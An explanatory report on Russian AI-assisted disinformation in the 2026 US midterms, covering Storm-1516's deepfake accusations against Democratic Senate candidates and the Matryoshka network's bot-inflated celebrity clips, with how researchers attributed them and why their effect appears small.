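# Foreign AI-enabled influence operations in the 2026 US midterm elections and why their effect appears to have been small

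## What is a foreign influence operation, and what did earlier US elections lead people to expect?

A foreign influence operation is an organised effort by a government or its agents to shape what people in another country think, say or do politically, often while hiding its origin. Several governments ran such operations before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The most visible came from Russian networks, which spread AI-made videos attacking Democratic candidates and had far better tools than in the 2024 election. The Democrats still won both chambers of Congress. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA), is an early attempt to explain why the operations appear to have had so little effect.

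Specialists were worried before the vote. In September, Tisler's *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (2026) described how foreign governments were changing their tactics, based on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors. Two weeks before election day, O'Neill's *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses* (2026) called it uncertain whether the American election-security system could adapt as quickly as foreign capabilities were growing.

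Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate, deciding whether President Donald Trump's Republican Party would keep control of Congress for the rest of his term. The Republicans started with a 53–47 majority in the Senate. To take control, the Democrats needed a net gain of four seats there and three in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). They gained nine in the Senate. Two weeks after the vote, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) reported that the last of these gains had brought the Democratic caucus (the party's senators and two independents who sit with them) to 56. In the House, where 218 seats make a majority, *Democrats may still win 3 more House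 seats* (Skinner, 2026) counted at least 259 for the Democrats by 2 December, with three contests still open.

Mesa attributed the wave to the war with Iran that began in February, persistently high prices, and the president's low approval rating, which had fallen to 31 percent in one survey. An operation against Democrats was therefore working against a strong trend in their favor. Results this lopsided make it unlikely that a hidden foreign effect decided who controls Congress, although single races could still be very close. Skinner noted that only 324 votes separated the candidates in one Minnesota district before a recount.

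### Influence and interference

People often use "meddling" for two activities that call for different evidence and different defences. James Lindsay distinguished them in *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations a month before the vote. He wrote it after a conversation with Jessica Brandt, who led the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 campaign. Influence operations try to shape an election by changing what voters prefer, what candidates say or do, or how parties operate. Election interference is a covert effort to disrupt voting or the counting of ballots. Lindsay's examples of interference include making bomb threats to polling places, locking up voting data with ransomware, hacking voter databases to change who may vote, and tampering with electronic vote counts.

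Influence operations vary in how much they conceal. State media such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua broadcast propaganda under their own names. In covert media campaigns, such as Russia's in 2016, operators spread false or misleading material without revealing who they are. Governments can also secretly send money to campaigns, which breaks US law. They typically do this through foreign citizens who donate to super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend without limit) or to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. Perception hacking means trying to make people believe that an election is manipulated, whether or not it is. It doesn't require access to voting machines, because a rumour of a break-in can be enough to convince people.

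A government that steals a campaign's e-mails and publishes them is trying to change what voters think. The computer intrusion does not by itself make this election interference, because it does not change any ballots. Threatening messages to voters are harder to classify. In 2020 Iranian operators posed as the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, and e-mailed Democratic voters demanding that they vote for Trump. US intelligence agencies classed this as influence because it did not affect the systems for registration, voting or counting.

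The agencies draw the line in the same place as Lindsay but use the terms differently. *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (National Intelligence Council, 2021) uses "influence" as the general term and "interference" for influence that targets technical aspects of the election. Journalists and lawyers use the terms more loosely. *ODNI and DHS/DOJ Release Reports on Foreign Interference in 2022 Elections* (Benjamin, 2023), for instance, describes Chinese and Russian information operations as attempts to interfere. The narrow sense of "interference" is more useful, because readers can otherwise take an official finding of "no interference" to mean that foreign governments did nothing, or that nothing they did worked.

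### How investigators decide who is responsible

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, described the method in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). Every cyber operation leaves a trail, which analysts compare with what they know of earlier incidents, the groups behind them and the tools those groups prefer. They then adjust their confidence to allow for rival explanations. They usually judge whether the incident stands alone, who probably carried it out and why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it.

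Researchers outside government rarely have informers or intercepted messages, so they rely on visible evidence, such as accounts that promoted earlier fakes, websites that share servers or other infrastructure, and similarities in how the material was produced. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) gives an example from the last presidential campaign. Analysts tied a staged video containing a fabricated accusation against Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, to Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation that used similar methods in videos about voting in Pennsylvania and Georgia. Such evidence can show convincingly that the same group made two videos, but it is weaker evidence of who ordered them. Because an imitator can copy a style, a match in style counts for more when the accounts or servers also match.

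US agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. High confidence generally means that the judgement rests on consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. The National Intelligence Council warned that even a high-confidence judgement "might be wrong".

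Agencies with access to the same classified information can also disagree. The three agencies behind the 2017 assessment all concluded that Russia had tried to help Trump win, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this conclusion, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Outsiders can seldom settle such differences because the published versions omit the sources and methods behind the conclusions.

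### The record from 2016 to 2024

Current expectations about foreign influence operations date from the 2016 election. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate. Russian intelligence had access to the Democratic National Committee's networks from July 2015 until at least June 2016. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, then released stolen material through a website called DCLeaks, through WikiLeaks, and through "Guccifer 2.0", an invented persona who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. Russian state television and paid social media users added their own attacks. Russian intelligence also gained access to parts of several state and local election boards' systems, but the Department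 of Homeland Security judged that these were not the types of system that tally votes.

The agencies did not try to establish whether any of this changed the outcome, because they monitor foreign actors and do not analyse American public opinion. The National Intelligence Council set the same limit on its work on the 2020 election. Lindsay explains that too many things drive a voter's choice for anyone to isolate the effect of an influence operation. No official finding therefore supports either the widespread belief that Russia decided the 2016 election or the belief that it made no difference.

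In 2020 Russia worked more through intermediaries. The agencies judged with high confidence that Putin had authorised operations against Joe Biden, and that people linked to Russian intelligence had laundered misleading or unsubstantiated allegations through American media organisations, officials and prominent individuals, some of them close to Trump. Laundering a story means passing it through others to hide its origin and make it look independent. Iran ran a covert campaign against Trump and increased its false social media accounts to at least several thousand to support it.

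Intelligence officials disagreed about China. The majority judged with high confidence that Beijing had considered trying to change the result but decided against it, because neither candidate offered enough to justify the risk of exposure. The intelligence council's senior officer for cyber issues dissented, judging with moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements. Neither side claimed that China had interfered with the voting process, and the agencies had no indications that any foreign actor had tried to alter registration, ballots, counting or reported results.

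Trump reopened the matter in a televised address on 16 July 2026, alleging that China had illicitly acquired 220 million American voter files. Documents the White House released with the speech gave more detail on Chinese collection of voter data. They did not change the agencies' rejection of his claims about 2020, as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims*. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) reported that they also included the judgement that election systems "would be difficult to manipulate".

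The 2022 midterms are the closest officially assessed precedent for 2026. More foreign actors took part than in 2018, but US intelligence agencies knew of no leader who had ordered a campaign on the scale of Russia's in 2016, according to ABC 17 News' *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle*. The agencies had high confidence that China had "tacitly approved" efforts in a handful of races involving members of both parties. Smaller foreign actors favoured narrower methods. ODNI's *Other Countries’ Activities During the 2022 Election Cycle* (2023) reports that some directed campaign contributions to candidates they expected to promote their interests.

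The public record for 2024 is thinner. Iranian hackers breached Trump's campaign that year. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024) reports that in January a GRU unit tried to recruit an American, who probably did not know whom he or she was dealing with, to organise protests. US intelligence agencies finished their full assessment of the election in 2025 but had not published it by September 2026, when Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026) described its contents. His unnamed sources said the agencies had found no evidence of successful interference by any foreign adversary, but had concluded that Russia, Iran and China each ran influence campaigns. They said Russia's was the most significant and sought to help Trump against Harris, while China concentrated on particular races.

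This second-hand account is consistent with the earlier published assessments that foreign governments mostly left voting machinery alone because they thought influence campaigns were more effective. The account does not measure how many voters those campaigns persuaded.

### The "AI election" of 2024

Many people had expected AI to change how the 2024 election went. It was the first US presidential election since tools for generating images, audio and video became available to almost anyone, and it fell in a year when 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) cites a survey in which nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected it to be used mostly for good.

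An early incident seemed to confirm these expectations. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The recording was a deepfake, which is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An American political consultant had hired a street magician to make it, and the magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Federal regulators banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns.

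The 2024 election did not bring the expected flood of AI-generated misinformation. Tuquero found that the most widely circulated false claims relied mostly on older techniques, such as plain text posts and real footage taken out of context. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Foreign operators also used AI, but the larger operations more often hired actors for staged videos. In late September 2024, the Foreign Malign Influence Center concluded that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence efforts. It judged that foreign actors would pose a real threat only if they got around the restrictions built into AI tools, avoided detection, and got the material to the right audience.

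Observers disagreed about why AI had mattered so little. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that people who wanted to mislead voters had not needed AI. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, partly credited precautions by companies and state legislatures. Schneier and Sanders gave the companies less credit, because political use of OpenAI's tools was widespread even though its systems had refused a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates.

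This disagreement matters for 2026 because better and more widely available tools should have made that election worse if restrictions had held AI back, but should have mattered much less if deceivers simply had easier methods. In September 2026, officials told congressional staff that the spread of AI tools had brought a wider range of actors into influence campaigns, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and other foreign groups with few resources, Matishak reported.

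## What did Russia's Storm-1516 operation do?

In the two weeks before the election, fabricated videos on X accused three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violent threats. The candidates were James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Researchers attributed the videos about Talarico and Brown to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the staged accusation against Kamala Harris in 2024. The evidence of Russian involvement in the Jackson video is much weaker.

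### What Russia wanted

Researchers and US officials say Russia tries to deepen divisions among Americans, weaken their confidence in democracy and reduce US support for Ukraine, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that Ukraine has to be the main issue for Moscow. Intelligence officials have long held that Russia favours Trump and attacks Democrats for this reason. In the weeks before the vote, Trump eased sanctions on Russia and put more pressure on Ukraine to stop fighting, which gave Moscow a further motive to help his party keep Congress.

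Researchers doubt that the operators expect to change many voters' minds. Linvill thinks it is very hard to persuade anyone of anything, and that Storm-1516 instead uses stories already circulating among Americans to reinforce what people believe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, said posts in the last days of a campaign are meant to stir anger or fear and so affect who turns out to vote. Both are inferring intentions from the material and its timing, since no Russian planning document for 2026 has become public.

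On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters about a classified briefing on election security. They had requested it from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They could not give details, but they described the same kind of online campaign that intelligence agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024, as Landay reported in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (2026). Himes called it "the same old, same old" and said that one of its themes was distrust of voting machines.

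Accounts of whom Russia opposed differ a little. Warner said that Russia was "going after Democrats". According to NPR, the two lawmakers had seen a classified report showing that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026), which draws on an interview the lawmakers gave to Politico, reports only that they believed Russia could target Ukraine's supporters in both parties. Matishak noted in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026) that both lawmakers hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been. These accounts are compatible if Russia chooses its targets largely by their position on Ukraine and most of those targets are Democrats. All three candidates in the October videos were Democrats, but the fabricated accusations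 concerned their personal conduct rather than Ukraine.

Warner and Himes are Democrats, and their party stood to gain if voters saw attacks on its candidates as Russian. Nobody outside government can check their summary against the classified text. But it is consistent with the assessments the intelligence agencies published after the 2016 and 2020 elections, and the two lawmakers did not exaggerate the threat to voting itself. Himes said nothing suggested that any country had the capability or the intent to interfere with it. They also said their access to intelligence had improved under Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

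The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the briefing, or when the Associated Press asked about the videos a week later. Russia has denied meddling in earlier US elections.

### The operation and its method

Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren first noticed Storm-1516 in late 2023, when new YouTube channels began posting videos of supposed whistleblowers describing corruption in Ukraine. The videos had similar visuals and scripts, and the same accounts promoted them. Microsoft named the activity Storm-1516 in April 2024 and later renamed it Neva Flood after concluding that a Russian state actor was responsible. This history comes from YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article on an activist site that does not name its writers. The article is a useful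 guide, but its claims are weaker when they don't rely on governments or established researchers.

VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Ukraine's leaders were the target of 35, and about 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States. The operations went through three stages:

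1. A throwaway account, or a paid stranger posing as a witness, posts the fake.
2. Websites made to look like news outlets republish it as a report.
3. Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks push it to a wider audience.

By the third stage the laundering is complete.

Paid influencers have become a more important part of this chain. Linvill compared this to a company paying someone popular to praise its shoes. The influencers belong to the audience they address and know what it wants to hear, so a false story from them sounds less foreign than one from Russian state television.

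According to YAC News, Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran until his death in 2023, and took over some of its staff. It is linked to the Russian state through a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist writer Alexander Dugin. In December 2024 the US Treasury found that the GRU had paid the think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. A year later Britain imposed sanctions on the think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516. These findings are good grounds for calling the operation Russian and suspecting that the GRU helps fund it, but they don't show who ordered any particular video. YAC News also noted that no public evidence shows contact between the operation and Trump's campaign or Republican organisations.

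Russian operators also targeted Europe in 2026. Linvill said they had used the same approach in half a dozen countries there in the previous six months, always portraying a candidate as degenerate, corrupt or incapable.

### The Talarico videos, from first post to removal

Texas opened early voting on Monday 19 October. The next day, an X account posted two videos of a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico, who once taught at a San Antonio middle school. The man made a fabricated accusation of sexual assault against Talarico. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) notes that people could already vote and that two weeks of the campaign remained.

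The account was a month old and had few followers. Its profile listed its location as the United States, but X had publicly flagged that it might be connecting through a proxy, such as a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location.

Fifteen other accounts shared the post immediately. Linvill identified them as bots, meaning accounts run wholly or partly by software that pose as people.

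The larger push came about 12 hours after the first post, when three X accounts with large followings posted one of the two videos themselves, bringing the accusation to their followers. Researchers said that all three had promoted earlier Storm-1516 stories. One had advertised for paid partnerships on X, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that somebody paid for its post. Other accounts then reposted these posts in replies to politicians and journalists. A reaction from any of these people, even an angry one, would have spread the story further.

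Alethea counted about 857,000 views on one of the videos within 24 hours. By late Wednesday, 21 October, X had suspended the account that started it and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts. Meduza, citing NBC News, reported that one post had more than 1.3 million views.

Neither number measures exposure, because a displayed view does not show who was reached or whether they were Texans who had yet to vote. Automated accounts had inflated the views of another Russian network, Matryoshka, that autumn, but it is unknown whether something similar happened here. Three accounts with established followings were involved, so some of the audience was probably real, but there is no sound way to convert the views into a number of voters.

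This account of the first two days does not include VIGINUM's second and third stages. The operation didn't need a fake news site or a Russian embassy because a new account, a few bots and three influencers could spread the video on a single platform. This made the operation quick but also left it vulnerable to one company suspending the accounts. X did so within two days, which is fast for an election dispute, but the video had already collected most of a million displayed views.

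### Real actors with other people's faces

Storm-1516 became known for staged testimony. YAC News reported that Linvill's team found the operation had repeatedly hired West African migrants living in St Petersburg as actors. An actor can play an invented whistleblower convincingly enough, but cannot pass for a real person whose photographs are online.

AI face-swapping removes this difficulty. An actor records the scene, and software replaces his face with one made to resemble somebody else. Linvill describes this as a hallmark of Storm-1516 videos. It lets the operation impersonate a witness whose name and connection to the candidate are real. A suspicious viewer who looked up Talarico's career would find that he had been a teacher, and might take that as support for the video's other claims.

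How much of the Talarico material is synthetic remains slightly uncertain. Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, judged it very likely that both videos were deepfakes. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, examined one for an Associated Press report, published by MPR News as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), and concluded that AI had probably generated it. His description could fit a face-swapped actor or a figure made entirely by software, though the latter would depart from the operation's usual practice. The simplest evidence against the video is that the real former student told a reporter he was not the man in it, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on the Talarico case.

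The operators also seem to have reused an earlier plot. In October 2024, Storm-1516 released a video in which a man posing as a former student made a similar fabricated accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate and also a former teacher.

### The fake newscasts about Brown and Jackson

The video about Sherrod Brown appeared six days later and used a simpler technique. Brown, a former senator, was running against the Republican Jon Husted. The one-minute clip imitated a report by WOIO, a Cleveland television station known as Cleveland 19, and contained fabricated accusations of sexual assault.

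Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on the Brown video traced the footage to a real newscast of 21 October. Both versions show the same anchor, with the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen, and begin with a few of the same words. The real anchor then went on to an attack advertisement in the race for governor of Ohio, while in the fake a synthetic voice delivered the accusations. The detection tool Hive Moderation put the likelihood of AI-generated speech at 88.4 percent, based on nine seconds of the clip. That score would be modest evidence by itself, but the original broadcast is much better evidence because anyone can compare it with the fake.

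Farid called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake". Its makers put a new soundtrack on a recording of local news, without needing an actor or an invented face. This may have been a sensible way to try to damage a Senate candidate, since people who distrust national media often still know their local anchor.

The earliest copy of the clip that investigators found went up at 6:58 p.m. UTC on 26 October, from an account that X later suspended. A second account posted it more than seven and a half hours later. By then, an anonymous research group called the Gnida Project had probably named Storm-1516 as the source, since its post is dated 26 October. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of media, published the same conclusion the next day.

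Troy Jackson, who was challenging the Republican senator Susan Collins in Maine, became the third target on 28 October. A fake report bearing the name of the Maine station WABI made the fabricated claim that he had threatened his staff with violence. Kim Petry, the station's general manager, said that WABI had neither produced nor aired the video, that it appeared to use a synthetic voice, and that the station had asked X to remove it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on the Jackson video reports that the same detector gave a 99.1 percent likelihood that the speech was AI-generated, but only 12.3 percent for the pictures, as one would expect if a fake voice had been laid over real news footage.

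### Who attributed the videos, and on what grounds

The evidence of Storm-1516's involvement is strongest for the Talarico videos. Graphika attributed them to the operation with high confidence on 21 October, a day after they appeared. Clemson University, Alethea and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reached the same conclusion. Linvill relied mainly on the fact that accounts that shared the videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The apparent face-swap and the reuse of the Walz plot also supported the attribution.

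These organisations worked separately but looked largely at the same public posts. Their agreement shows that specialists find the evidence convincing, but it is weaker evidence than four independent discoveries would be. The classified briefing adds little on this point. When Warner mentioned Talarico to reporters, he referred to news reports about AI-made advertisements and did not say that intelligence had traced the videos to Moscow. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in past elections, did not respond to the Associated Press's questions.

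NewsGuard wrote only that the Brown video "appears to be" the work of Storm-1516, based on its format and the pattern of accounts that spread it. Linvill also called it a likely product of the network because of the accounts involved. The attribution is therefore probable, but there is somewhat less evidence for it than in the Talarico case.

Russian authorship of the Jackson video is plausible but unproven. Lead Stories showed that the video was fake and mentioned the Brown clip as another fabricated newscast, but did not attribute either the Jackson video or its first known post to Russia. YAC News attributed the video to Storm-1516 on 2 November. It closely resembles the Brown clip: both are dubbed local newscasts about a Democratic Senate candidate and supposed complaints from staff, and they appeared within two days of each other. But the Brown clip had already received national coverage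 by then, and a domestic imitator with a voice generator could have copied it.

### The people whose names the videos used

To make its accusations believable, the operation attributed them to real people, who then had to publicly deny making them. One was Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier. The fake newscast showed pictures of her and other former staff members, and attributed claims to her. She told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up".

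"It's my name, it's my reputation," she said. She was also upset that the video had used her to harm Brown, and called on Congress to regulate "AI slop".

Responding was more awkward for her than for a candidate. Talarico had a spokesman, JT Ennis, who could answer with a statement about deepfakes and foreign bots, and a campaign to repeat it. A former intern or pupil has no such help, and denying the story to a journalist ties their name more closely to it. Removing the posts helps only partly. MPR News reported that X had taken down the first posts about both Talarico and Brown, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

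The two television stations suffered similar but lesser harm. WABI had to ask viewers to check its reports on its website and official accounts, because its name and presentation were no longer enough to show that a clip was genuine.

### Other releases up to and after election day

It is hard to establish what Storm-1516 produced for the midterms beyond these three cases. NPR reported that Russian operations had also spread fabricated news reports accusing Democratic candidates of corruption, and messages about Democrats turning away from Israel, but did not attribute these to a particular network. Warner named Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia alongside Talarico as a target of fake AI-made advertisements, but his remark is too general to show that Storm-1516 targeted Ossoff.

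Researchers expected the operation to release fakes about voting itself as election day approached. In 2024 it had released a staged video that purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump. A similar fake in 2026 would have been an attempt at perception hacking and could have helped anyone who wanted to dispute a close count. It remains unclear whether Storm-1516 made one. The last of the three Senate fabrications dates from 28 October, six days before the vote, and there is no well-documented release by the operation on election day or in the weeks after it.

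## How did the Matryoshka network's fake clips get such large view counts?

Matryoshka, the other Russian network that attacked Democrats before the midterms, posted short fake clips on X that showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views. Researchers concluded that bots had probably generated most of those views. Using automated accounts to raise a post's view count without a matching human audience is called view inflation.

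Storm-1516 stages a few elaborate accusations and relies on influencers to spread them. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reported that Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had linked at least 52 stories to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and early October 2024, or about one every eight days. Matryoshka posts five to ten clips a day at fixed times, each no more than a minute long. That figure comes from 黃 (2026), *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉！假冒媒體抹黑民主黨 動員機器人灌水衝破10萬觀看*, a Taiwanese news article that relays a Bloomberg analysis. One story can include several videos, so the comparison is rough, but at that pace Matryoshka would post 52 clips in less than two weeks.

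### Names and earlier campaigns

Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks pro-Russian bots and also goes by Bot Blocker, named the network after the Russian nesting doll. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports in *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) that the bots hide behind one another and spread stories in layers across several platforms, which makes the source harder to find. The network is also commonly called Operation Overload because it swamps journalists and fact-checkers with requests to check its fakes. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679.

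The network began in September 2023 and at first mainly tried to weaken Western support for Ukraine. By the following year it was imitating celebrities. Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024) describes a fake Netflix documentary attacking the International Olympic Committee, narrated by an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. In the final hours of the 2024 presidential campaign, videos in the operation's style imitated the FBI and news organisations to make false claims of election fraud. *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found that Chinese bots had amplified these videos, although the videos appeared to be Russian.

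Matryoshka was running campaigns in several other countries when it turned to the midterms. The Insider reported that the Armenian campaign had been running since October 2025. On 18 August 2026, less than a month before Sweden's election, Matryoshka released at least six videos attacking the governing parties, Ukraine and Germany. Nazari and Smirnova documented in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that each video used the name of a different news organisation, including the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter and the news agency AFP. The operators only had to change the targets and logos for the American campaign.

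### The clips against Democrats

The celebrity clips began appearing on X in early September. They showed actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, apparently attacking Democrats, and some urged viewers to join a campaign under the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. According to *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026), the operators took real footage of the celebrities, altered the audio and added CNN's logo. Making these clips takes less work than making a Storm-1516 video because it requires no actor or set.

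Bot Blocker gave The Insider details of 16 such clips. At least eight posts on 11 and 12 September carried two clips each. In most of the clips, the celebrity claims to have "learned something" so disturbing about the Democrats that they can no longer vote for the party, then asks viewers to share the clip and reject Democratic candidates. The invented complaints ranged from corruption to support for Ukraine's government. One clip attacked Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, with a fabricated claim about immigration.

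Other clips imitated news reports. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as finding "scores" of clips with false allegations against Democratic candidates. One carried the CBS News logo and a fabricated claim that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia owned undeclared property. Senator Warner may have had such clips in mind when he named Ossoff as a target.

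Bloomberg found that the network had attacked Democratic candidates in 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate. Some of these were probably races that nobody expected to be close. An operator trying to swing particular seats would have chosen more carefully, so the breadth suggests that volume mattered more than any single result. It also fits what Representative Himes told reporters about the Russian efforts, as published by NPR: "They're throwing everything out there to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy."

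Greenfield (2026), in *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, a column in the conservative FrontPage Magazine, disputed that the clips were Russian, arguing that a teenager with a gaming computer could have made them. That is true, but the attribution rests on the accounts that posted the clips. Bot Blocker gave The Insider links to the original posts, which confirmed that the accounts belonged to the Matryoshka network. However, much of the reporting relies on this one anonymous group to identify the network's accounts. AFP's fact-checkers wrote only that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka, which fits the public evidence better than Bloomberg's unqualified attribution.

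Some coverage also confused the two Russian networks. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) first linked the celebrity clips to organisations like Storm-1516 and only later named Matryoshka. The difference matters when judging reach, because influencers with established followings helped spread Storm-1516's Talarico video, and Matryoshka's clips had no comparable help.

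### A jump, then a standstill

Bloomberg's analysis of 16 October, drawing on Bot Blocker's observations, reported that some clips gained as many as 200,000 views in their first hour. The view counts then stopped rising, and the posts drew almost no likes or reposts, according to Meduza's summary.

Bots can add views without anyone watching, and the evidence that they did so here is less the rapid rise in views than the sudden stop. Real viewers can also cause a rapid rise, for instance when somebody with a large following reposts a clip. But their interest usually fades over hours or days, as more people log on and some of them share the clip. A count that climbs to 200,000 within an hour and then stays there looks more like the work of bots that had stopped.

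The lack of likes and reposts points the same way. MS NOW, the American news channel formerly called MSNBC, reported in September that the campaign had not gone viral and that its most popular posts had drawn only dozens of interactions. If a post with 200,000 displayed views drew 50 interactions, that would be one for every 4,000 views. (The September posts were not necessarily the ones with the highest counts, so this is only an illustration.)

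Research by the company Two Six Technologies, described in VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, found that a typical fake account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. A Matryoshka post with a few dozen interactions was therefore doing fairly well for a fake account's post, but its view count was unusually high.

Mother Jones estimated that one such post had probably reached only a few thousand X users. *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written comparison of coverage by 18 outlets, reports the estimate but does not explain how the magazine arrived at it. If a post displaying 200,000 views had reached 3,000 people, its real audience would be 1.5 percent of the displayed number. That is plausible given the missing likes and reposts, but it is a rough guess about one post and cannot be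 used to calculate the reach of the whole campaign.

Other explanations are possible for parts of the pattern. X could have restricted a post after the first hour, which would also have frozen its count, but this would not explain why so few people had responded by then. Some people watch political videos without liking or sharing anything. The 200,000 figure is also a maximum, and clips with lower counts may have had a larger share of human viewers.

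Matryoshka usually also releases its videos on Telegram, on Bluesky and in closed group chats, which the view counts on X don't cover. Outsiders can't easily see how far a clip spreads in a closed chat. The evidence from X is good enough to conclude that far fewer people saw the clips there than the view counts suggested. It doesn't show that nobody saw them, or how many of the viewers could vote in the races concerned.

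### Why an operator would want false views

Fake engagement is cheap and easy to buy, according to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies strategic communications. The centre tested the market by buying engagement on seven platforms, and received over 100,000 units of it from more than 30,000 fake accounts. Matryoshka's operators may have used a similar supplier or run the bots themselves. Either way, the fake views probably cost little compared with finding 200,000 willing viewers.

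The operators may have wanted the early views to make a clip look popular, so that X's ranking system would recommend it to real users who didn't follow the account. The view counts then stopped rising, which suggests that this didn't work, because a clip that X was recommending widely would have kept gaining views. The operators also faked few likes and reposts, which would have made the popularity more convincing.

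A high view count can also impress people directly. A voter who sees a clip with 200,000 views may assume that many others have taken it seriously, and a journalist may decide that it is too prominent to ignore. Gordon says the counts were inflated to make the stories seem more popular than they were. This explanation fits the evidence better because it doesn't depend on a ranking system responding to the count.

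The operators may also have wanted high view counts to impress officials in Russia. People running such a campaign for the state have to show results, and six-figure view counts look like success to an official who does not check the likes. This would explain why the operators made so many clips about so many candidates but did so little to spread them. It remains conjecture without documents showing how the operators report on their work or how they are paid.

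### Did fact-checkers and journalists spread the clips?

Matryoshka has long tried to get its critics to spread its claims. Its accounts tag major news organisations in their posts, and its operators send fact-checkers many e-mails asking them to investigate the false claims. A newsroom that responds can bring a claim to far more people than the original post did. According to the anonymous blog post *The Kremlin's Disinformation Network "Matryoshka" and Its Manipulation of the FBI* (2024), the group Bot Blocker thought the fake FBI videos of 2024 were similarly part of a plan to draw the attention of US intelligence and the public to false information.

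Fake views make this tactic more effective. Fact-checkers can't investigate every rumour, and they often consider how widely a claim has spread when choosing which to check. An inflated count can therefore lead them to check a clip that almost nobody has seen.

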